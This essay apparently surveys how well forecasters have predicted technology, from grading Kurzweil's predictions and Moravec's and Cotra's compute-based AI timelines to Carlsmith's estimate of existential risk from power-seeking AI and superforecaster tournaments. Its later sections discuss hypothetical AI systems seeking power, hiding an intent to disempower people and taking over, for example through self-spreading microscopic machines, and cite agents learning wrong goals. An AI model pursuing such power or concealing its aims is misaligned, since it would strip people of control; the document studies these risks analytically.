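Splitting a prediction into parts also changes the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. The volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, so the prediction scored 50% even though its main claim was wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in an earlier assessment of the book. He counted 147 in the later one. If forecasts each have three independent parts, and each part has a 70% chance of being right, a grader who counts the parts separately will mark 70% correct on average, while one who requires all three will mark 34% correct.

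Kurzweil also graded his own predictions leniently. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery by 2009, and he marked this correct because people carried smartphones in their pockets and pinned music players to their blouses. One of Armstrong's readers marked it wrong. Kurzweil also counted "three-dimensional chips are commonly used" as true because of the image sensors in cameras, although he cited analysts who expected one leading type of such chips to reach 6% of the market by 2015. He argued that predictions only a few years late were essentially correct because the book had given decades, not exact years.

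The volunteers could err in the other direction, since some of them may not have heard of products that existed. One reader suggested showing them Kurzweil's evidence to see how many grades they would change, which would have separated disagreements about the facts from disagreements about how to interpret the predictions. Interpretation probably matters more. One reader who graded some predictions independently gave Kurzweil 10% to 20% where Armstrong had given him more than 50%, mainly because Armstrong accepted a prediction as "weakly true" if most of it was right, while the reader required every part to be right.

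After a prediction is graded, its grades still have to be combined. For the 2019 predictions, 34 volunteers used a scale from 1 (true) through 2 (weakly true) to 5 (false). A critic of Luu later tried several ways of deciding which of the 105 predictions the volunteers had found true.

| Rule for calling a prediction true | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "True" was the most common grade | 14 | 13% |
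| The average grade was better than "weakly true" | 8 | 8% |
| The median grade was "true" | 6 | 6% |
| The average grade was nearer to "true" than to "weakly true" | 3 | 3% |

The same grades give a result more than four times as high under the first rule as under the last, but all four results are far below the roughly one third of predictions that the volunteers had found true for 2009. Kurzweil made both sets of predictions in the same book, so the fall is some evidence that he did worse at twenty years than at ten. Several of the failed predictions came true late. In 2020 a reader noted that speech recognition, live captions and everyday machine translation had become good enough only in the last few years, and that the carbon-nanotube chips Kurzweil expected showed no sign of arriving. His forecasts about software have tended to come true after their dates, while many of those about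 hardware and biology have not come true.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether people who think seriously about the distant future predict it well. He worried that famous forecasters might owe their fame to luck, so he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three best-known science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. This only reduces the problem, because Clarke owes some of his fame to proposing communications satellites in 1945.

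Arb Research, a consultancy, collected about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and extracted hundreds of predictions, nearly all for at least thirty years ahead. It graded each one for accuracy and for difficulty, which ranged from things that were already common knowledge to things that no existing trend suggested. The difficulty grades tried to supply the baseline that Albright's study lacked, although the graders had to judge in hindsight what had been obvious decades earlier.

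Asimov got about half of his predictions right, including some that were far from obvious. Clarke's success rate was similar, but Karnofsky found his correct predictions less impressive. Heinlein got about 35% right, helped by safe predictions such as the absence of time travel. Karnofsky called the overall record mediocre but not hopeless. He concluded that forecasts of advanced AI deserve to be taken seriously, since forecasters put far more work into them than novelists put into casual remarks.

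Gavin Leech, who runs Arb Research and helped with the scoring, often smirked at a claim and then realised that it had come true under a different name. A hurried grader would have marked such predictions wrong, which is the opposite of the error Kurzweil made when he graded himself. Old predictions are the most likely to be misjudged this way because their vocabulary has aged.

Luu disputes Karnofsky's view that the record of futurists is acceptable, and in particular that Kurzweil's was somewhere between mediocre and fine. Karnofsky judged Kurzweil's record by comparing the "true" and "weakly true" grades with the "false" and "weakly false" ones. Luu objects that a prediction is false as written unless it is fully true. He also objects to adding up all the individual grades, because the volunteers could skip questions, so some predictions received more grades than others. And he does not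 trust LessWrong readers to be good judges.

The critic who produced the four counts accepted much of this but not Luu's conclusion. Removing the volunteers who skipped many questions did not change the counts. Nearly half of the volunteers gave their names, so anyone could look up their writing and judge their competence. The critic also thought it misleading to put a prediction that comes true a year late in the same class as one that never comes true. Of the 14 predictions that the volunteers most often graded "true", the critic agreed that 8 were true and thought 5 or 6 of these were not trivial.

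Luu's rule is better for someone who needs to act on a date, such as a company deciding when to launch a product. Karnofsky's is better for someone who wants to know what kinds of change to expect in the coming decades, because a technology that arrives five years late still counts for that purpose. Neither rule accounts for how hard the predictions were. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, explaining that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and takes the other side of other people's bad bets. That is a good way to win money, but readers learn little about the future from a prediction that something improbable will not happen. Luu also refused to grade predictions that something "may" happen, because no outcome can prove them wrong. This is fair, but it leaves out predictions where a futurist admitted to being unsure.

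None of these futurists gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate a proper Brier score for them. The best available substitute would be a record of what ordinary informed readers thought of the same predictions when they were new. One commenter on Armstrong's results had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school when it came out, had marked in the margins which predictions seemed right, and offered to look for the copy. Similar marks from a few dozen readers would be better evidence about Kurzweil's skill than another round of grading in hindsight.

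## Dating human-level AI from computing power

Kurzweil predicted when inventions would arrive by projecting the falling price of computing until the power each one needed became affordable. Nobody knows how much computing power a machine as able as a person would need, so forecasters who use this method have had to estimate it, and most have started from the human brain.

### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that a retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. Vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about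 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec then asked when a machine that fast would cost $1,000, since nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. The computers in the robots of the mid-1990s were about a million times too slow, a gap of 20 doublings. Closing it would take 20 years at the late-1990s pace of one doubling a year, or 30 years at the 1980s pace of one every 18 months. He predicted that the $1,000 machine would arrive in the 2020s.

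Moravec thought the chess computer Deep Blue supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of that power and played about as well as Garry Kasparov, who might plausibly use his brain at one thirtieth efficiency when playing chess. But Moravec had no separate measure of Kasparov's efficiency, so he could have explained almost any result this way.

His dates had changed a good deal by then. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he expected human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". He later set out the history of his estimates in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

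| Estimate | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project like Apollo, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot*, 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Between his first estimate and his last, Moravec's figure for the brain's computing power rose 100-fold, and the price he assumed for a machine to match it fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a factor of more than a million. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, the first change delays human-level AI by ten years and the second by at least thirty. His date therefore depended more on who he assumed would pay for the machine than on his estimate of the brain's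 power.

The hardware Moravec forecast arrived roughly on time. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2025 for $1,999 does about 10^14 operations a second. But Moravec's figure is for running a mind, and training one takes far more computation. He expected manufacturers to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own and then copy the result, but he didn't estimate how much computation the training would take. In Epoch AI's data, the first model to take more than 10^26 operations to train was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The training computer Moravec described would have needed more than thirty years to do that many operations.

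### Six estimates of the computation needed

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based her forecast on the computation needed for training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. The brain shows that some amount is enough, and she put its speed at about 10^15 operations a second. It is less clear what counts as the brain's training, so she used six answers, which she called biological anchors.

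| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | About half a minute per training example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | About nine hours per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
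| Neural network, long tasks | About a year per example | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | No estimate | 10% |

The first 32 years of life last about 10^9 seconds, so a brain does about 10^24 operations in that time. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because machines learn less efficiently than children. The language model GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft, had been trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. But she argued that if 10^27 operations were enough, some company would probably have trained a human-level model already. She therefore ruled out anything below the 10^23 operations that AlphaStar had used and gave less probability to amounts between that and 10^27, which raised the median to 10^28.

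For the neural-network anchors she assumed a model that runs ten times as fast as the brain and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The computation is then

(operations per second) × (seconds per training example) × (number of examples).

A "second" here is the time the model needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. The number of examples grows with the number of parameters, and their length depends on the work the model must do. A model that answers customers' calls could learn from very short examples, because the right reply seldom depends on how the call ends. One that must master new skills over months, as people do, may need examples that last a year. Cotra called the length of the examples her biggest source of uncertainty. Each step, from short to medium or from medium to long, makes the examples about 1,000 times as long and the total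 computation about 3,000 times as large.

The genome anchor keeps the very long examples but assumes only 750 million parameters, on the grounds that evolution searched among small genomes rather than whole brains. Cotra doubted it because mice have a genome of about the same size. If so few parameters were enough, a model with a tenth of a mouse's brainpower that could pick up new games in minutes would have cost only about $2 million to train, yet researchers had tried to build one and none had succeeded.

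To estimate the computation performed over the course of evolution, Ajeya Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds, about the time since the first neurons, by 10^21 animals alive at any moment and 10^4 operations per second for each animal. She assumed the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm.

### When somebody can pay for it

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that three trends would bring these amounts within reach. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms halve the operations needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

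A simplified calculation for the medium-task anchor shows how these combine. Cotra started from a run that costs $1 billion in 2025, when a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 operations. By 2044 computing is about 190 times cheaper, so a dollar buys about 8 × 10^19. Spending has reached its limit, about $430 billion if American GDP grows 3% a year, which buys about 3 × 10^31 operations. Better algorithms have cut the requirement a thousandfold, the most Cotra allowed for this anchor, from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31, so the run becomes affordable in about 2044. Cotra's own curves flatten gradually, which makes the date somewhat later, and she repeated the calculation over the whole range of each anchor.

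Her combined result was an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052 that she rounded to 2050. The chance rises slowly after 2050 because two of the three trends, spending and algorithmic progress, have reached their limits by then. Affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 2.6-fold a year through the 2030s. After those limits it grows only about 1.4-fold a year, so each tenfold increase takes more than seven years.

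In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. She also listed reasons for later dates, including regulation and the size of the investments needed.

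### Which input moves the date

The time needed to reach a given amount of computation is the number of orders of magnitude remaining divided by the number gained each year. If computation starts at 10^25 operations and grows by half an order of magnitude a year, it reaches 10^30 in 10 years and 10^35 in 20. If it grows by a full order of magnitude a year, it reaches those levels in 5 and 10 years.

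Doubling the growth rate therefore brings 10^35 ten years closer. At the slower rate, a forecaster would have to reduce the requirement 100,000-fold to get the same ten years, so small corrections to the requirement barely change the date. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* recalculated the evolution anchor in two ways and got upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 operations instead of 10^41. Even the larger correction changes the date by less than a year and a half at the slower rate.

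The choice of anchor matters much more, since the lowest and highest are 13 factors of ten apart, or 26 years at the slower rate. But it affects the spread of the forecast more than its middle. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that keeping only the medium-task anchor barely changes the result, because the others lie on both sides of it.

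Cotra put most of her work into estimating how much computation human-level AI would require. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out in 2022 that she spent relatively little time on computing prices, algorithms and spending, as she had said herself. She spent the least time on algorithms, where her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal nobody has reached.

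### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the computation needed to build human-level AI depends on what researchers know about building it, which we cannot learn by measuring brains or evolution. He also expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and compared this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build at any reasonable price in 1900 but many people could in 1920. *Bio Anchors*, a digest of the dispute, paraphrases his prediction that, two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate putting human-level AI 30 years away.

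The computation a brain uses can be a very poor guide to what a machine needs for the same task. Moravec rated the brain at 100 million million instructions a second, but he also noted that people do general calculation at less than one instruction a second. A machine could therefore match people at calculation with far less computation than the brain uses. The error can also go the other way, since an early program may need far more computation than the brain does.

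Defenders of the report replied that Cotra had estimated the computing power needed to build AI by brute force, not predicted how people would build it. If researchers found a method that needed less, AI would come sooner. On this reading her dates are a soft upper limit. The reply is reasonable, but it gives up part of the claim, because the report gave a median date. Yudkowsky doubted even the upper limit, because people who don't know how to build AI might need more computing power than Cotra had allowed for.

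So far Yudkowsky has been right that the forecast was too late but wrong about why. He thought AI would come before 2050 either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because someone would find better ones. Astral Codex Ten judges that the first has happened. Companies have mostly made progress by training larger networks with steadily better algorithms. The biggest change in method, letting models compute for longer before they answer, arrived around 2024 and did not change the trend. Yudkowsky gave few dates, although Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions a not entirely serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds on 2030.

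In December 2025 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), where he argued that Open Philanthropy's forecast dates had been bad and had controlled its funding. Cotra had warned when she first posted the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), that her numbers were "very much in flux", so readers who took 2050 as a finding gave it more weight than she did.

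### Assumed and actual growth

Five years of data now show that effective computation, meaning operations adjusted for better algorithms, has grown faster than Cotra expected. Tom Davidson extended her model in 2023 by letting AI speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of both models with Epoch AI's measurements. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, because each year the largest training runs used 3.6 times as many operations and better algorithms made each operation about 3 times as productive.

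Cotra's assumptions about spending and hardware prices were close to what happened. She assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025, which implied 4 × 10^26 operations, and Grok-3 passed 10^26 in February of that year. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her assumptions with forecasts from a 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost about $35 million. Cotra's forecast, made two years earlier, was much closer to the actual cost.

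Both models badly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming about 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for roughly three quarters of the error in total growth. Most of the rest comes from physical computation, partly because companies ran their training for longer, which neither model allowed for. Cotra's adjustment to the AlexNet figure explains only part of her mistake, because even the unadjusted figure of about 1.7-fold a year is far short of the actual 3-fold. Researchers had already made the easy improvements on image recognition, and later work found much faster progress on harder tasks.

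The table below applies the two growth rates to her anchors, starting from the 10^23 operations used in the largest runs of 2020 and ignoring all limits on spending and algorithms.

| Anchor | Median operations | Reached at 3.6-fold a year | Reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short tasks | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2039 | 2030 |
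| Medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long tasks | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

Crox found much the same when he put the measured rates into Davidson's model, which then gave 2030. The later dates in the last column are less credible, because any company that multiplied its computation 3.6-fold a year until 2037 would reach some limit on money, chips or power. If growth slows before computation reaches the true requirement, the wait for human-level AI could be long.

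Astral Codex Ten says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, mostly because current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. This judges the date against other forecasts, since human-level AI has not yet arrived. The growth rates are measurements, but nobody has measured how much computing power human-level AI needs, and the recalculated date of 2030 depends on that amount as much as the original 2052 did.

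### What the model added to a guess

Cotra gave separate figures for prices, spending and algorithms, so Crox could find the one that was most wrong, replace it and see how far the date moved. The blogger Nostalgebraist had identified algorithms as the weak point before the data came in, complaining that Cotra based that forecast on a single paper about image recognition. Critics can do this only when a forecaster shows the inputs, and someone who had simply guessed 2050 in 2020 would have given them nothing to check by 2025.

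Some of the anchors can be tested before the forecast period ends. At the measured growth rate, the largest training runs passed the median of the lifetime anchor in about 2025, but no model has yet transformed the economy as the Industrial Revolution did. That counts against the anchor, although Cotra gave it only 5% weight and its range included much larger amounts of computation. At the same rate, the largest runs would reach the median of the short-task anchor in about 2028.

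Cotra showed her inputs but was still overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that she had used single values for the rates of progress in prices and algorithms where she should have used ranges. Her final distribution therefore left out the uncertainty in those rates and gave too low a chance of an early date. For example, a forecaster who is unsure whether computation will grow tenfold every year or every two years should be unsure whether 10^35 is 10 or 20 years away, even if the requirement is known exactly.

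The model's results also depend heavily on judgment. One forecaster recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet when it was new and getting a median of about 2030. If the same spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2050, a sceptic may suspect that people choose inputs to fit the date they already believe. The forecaster replied that working through the inputs had changed his mind, and that he openly relied on intuition too. Even so, two people who disagree about the date can at least find out which input they disagree about, and anyone can measure the growth rates within a few years.

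There is still no way to measure in advance how much computation human-level AI will need. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the idea of effective computation without basing the requirement on biology. It estimates the amount needed for an automated programmer from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete.

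## Putting a probability on machines taking over

Whether people would keep control of human-level AI is a separate question from when it will arrive. Good thought that depended on whether the first ultraintelligent machine was docile, but neither he nor Vinge estimated how likely people were to lose control. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, estimated that probability in a report he released in April 2021 and later published as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022).

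### Six steps to 5%

Carlsmith considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. These requirements are less demanding than those for Good's ultraintelligent machine, and the argument does not require an intelligence explosion.

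He then asked how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He split the question into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Product so far | Higher set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable price | 65% | 65% | 80% |
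| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power against our wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 60% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 75% |
| 5. This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 60% |
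| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% |

Carlsmith was least confident about steps 3 and 5. Developers select AI systems by how they behave in training, without directly controlling or understanding their aims, so he expected perfect safety to be very difficult. But he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. On step 5, he noted that $1 trillion is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of all humans permanently losing power.

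The sixth step is a value judgment, since someone might think the machines would run the world well. The relevant figure for a machine-control forecast is therefore the product of the first five probabilities, 5.4%.

The last column of the table shows how sensitive the answer is. Someone who is 10 to 20 percentage points more worried than Carlsmith about each of the first five steps gets

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 18%.

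Someone less worried by the same amounts gets 0.7%. The two answers differ by a factor of 25, yet hardly anyone could justify choosing 65% over 75%, or the reverse, for any of these steps. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses gave about 1% and 40%, and he reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value, from 40% to 46% for example, doubles the product. The revision is therefore well within the uncertainty he had already admitted.

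### Whether long chains push the answer down

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for US president, and gave him a 2% chance of passing them all. Trump won the nomination. In *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this forecast as an example of a general mistake, in which dividing almost any event into enough stages and multiplying their probabilities makes it look improbable. Six stages at 50% each give 1.6%.

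The main error is to treat the stages as more independent than they are. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a version of the argument on the Alignment Forum, concedes that a low chance for Trump may have been reasonable in advance. It argues that it was less reasonable to think that, if he had already passed four stages, he would have at best an even chance at each of the other two.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is hard to control, in which case each of five steps is 90% likely, and a 50% chance that it is easy to control, in which case each is 30% likely. Each step then has a 60% chance on its own, and multiplying the five chances together gives about 8%. The correct probability that all five steps happen is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, about 30%. Once four steps have happened, the forecaster should be almost sure that AI is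 hard to control and give the fifth an 89% chance.

Forecasters may also be reluctant to give very high probabilities. If someone never goes above 90%, multiplying the probabilities of six near-certain steps gives 53%, and multiplying twelve gives 28%, so the answer depends on how many steps that person divides the argument into.

Finally, the conclusion can be true even if one of the steps is false. In Vinge's argument about competition, for example, companies could hand over their decisions to perfectly obedient machines without step 3 happening.

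*Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021) discusses all three problems. Carlsmith seems to have avoided the first at step 4, where he wrote that the earlier steps raised the probability a lot. He also tried a three-step version, 65% × 35% × 20%, which again gives about 5%, but this is a weak check because he chose the numbers to be consistent with each other. He added only a percentage point or two for routes that the steps leave out. In reply to critics in the report's online discussion, he said that such routes made up no more than about half of the risk, which would allow the total to double.

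In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger objected to the result itself. He asked what the world would have to look like for the claim to seem even plausible, if the evidence now available could not raise Carlsmith's estimate above about 6%. He thought that anyone who carefully studies a question whose answer is yes should not end up 94% confident of no. But careful study often ends that way when an event is uncertain. In Bensinger's own counterexample, someone who draws a ball from an urn with seventeen colours should be confident that it won't be magenta, and will sometimes be wrong.

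Other forecasters worry more about the opposite error, overestimating a probability, as people did with Tversky and Kahneman's feminist bank teller. They think that listing the steps corrects it. Gregory Lewis, a forecaster who took part in the discussion, said that good forecasters often break questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go".

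Listing many routes to a disaster can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how small overestimates of each route add up. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one happens. If each really has a 1% chance, the total is under 10%. Multiplying steps and adding routes can both go wrong, but a forecaster who tries both and gets very different answers at least learns how unsettled the estimate is.

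### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a company that runs panels of superforecasters, to review the report and estimate the probability of each step. The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged each other as a team and made final forecasts in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the results. Other reviewers included the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave one of the lowest estimates.

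| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | 75% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| 5. People permanently lose power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |

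The superforecasters gave the first three steps higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. They thought such machines were more likely to arrive, and safe ones more likely to be much harder to build than unsafe ones, but they expected people to prevent or contain the damage. When asked directly for the overall probability, they gave 1%, five times the result of multiplying their probabilities for the steps. Multiplying the steps may have pushed the estimate down, or the direct estimate may have been too high. Part of the gap may also come from using group medians, because their product need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' products.

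Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' estimates, because he found few of their written arguments persuasive and was unsure how much to trust them on questions so far ahead. But he accepted that their lower numbers should make him a little less worried, since higher ones would have made him more worried.

At the other extreme is Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group Yudkowsky founded. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used the three-step version and gave the steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. That is more than three million times Thorstad's figure. Soares thought that if humanity survived, it would most likely be because it had more time than he expected.

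Much of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith is about whether machines will pass through a stage in which they can do serious harm but people can still stop them. Soares thought taking over the world mainly required thinking well enough, for example to design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once. He also thought a system that got 90% of the way to such a design would have far less than 90% of the power. Carlsmith replied that technologies usually improve gradually, as aeroplanes did after the first flights of a few hundred feet in 1903. He found it harder to describe how a takeover would happen without nanotechnology, engineered diseases or nearly unlimited hacking. If he is right about gradual improvement, smaller disasters should come first and give people a chance to respond.

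Thorstad's low figures come mainly from steps 3 and 5. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines instrumental convergence, which many people use to support the middle steps. This is the claim that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will seek it. Thorstad accepts that power would be useful to many agents but denies that they will therefore pursue it by any means. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To take over the world, a machine would have to care so little about people that it accepted their permanent loss of power.

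Researchers have shown that machines can learn the wrong goal. One program, rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. Thorstad objects that many of these examples involve very simple programs, and that language models understand instructions much better. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

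That answer is good evidence that the model knows what people want and much weaker evidence of what it would do. As Thorstad points out, a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to tell us. His criticism also affects the steps unequally. Step 4 needs only some of the systems in use to seek power, so it could happen even if most machines were scrupulous. Step 5 needs one or more machines to succeed in disempowering people. A claim can still be probable when the usual arguments fail to establish it, so his 0.1% for step 3 needs more support than the paper provides.

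### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Tetlock, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers wanted to find out whether people who disagreed about the risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics could persuade each other.

The participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, they saw another mixed team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

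Paying people for accurate forecasts about 2100 is impractical because most of them will not live to see the outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for such questions because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes for them are hard to find. The institute therefore paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments and for accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast.

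| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of people die within five years. Machines could take control without killing that many, and a human dictator could use machines to kill that many without losing control of them. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

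Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Several have suggested why. One said his group barely argued. Another spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and usually waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details. Written comments between near-strangers are a poor way to settle a complicated disagreement, so the result is weaker evidence than it first appears that such disagreements cannot be settled.

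The expert sample also had problems. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a major risk. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. The experts who joined and stayed may have been unusually worried.

Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have been better judges in general, or they may have assumed, as people often do, that others thought as they did. In a group where most estimates are low, that assumption leads people with low estimates to predict the others' forecasts well.

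In a separate survey, members of the public put the probability of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody tested this on the participants, so the format of the question could explain some of the gap between a figure like 0.38% and one like 3%.

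### The first scores

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to the outcomes of four questions about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

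| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low, but the experts gave each result 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this would be correct only if the questions were independent. Better language models raised all the scores together, so the true figure is much nearer to the ratio for a single question.

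The experts' advantage in AI may come from a habit of expecting technology to improve quickly. In climate technology, where progress was slow, they did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

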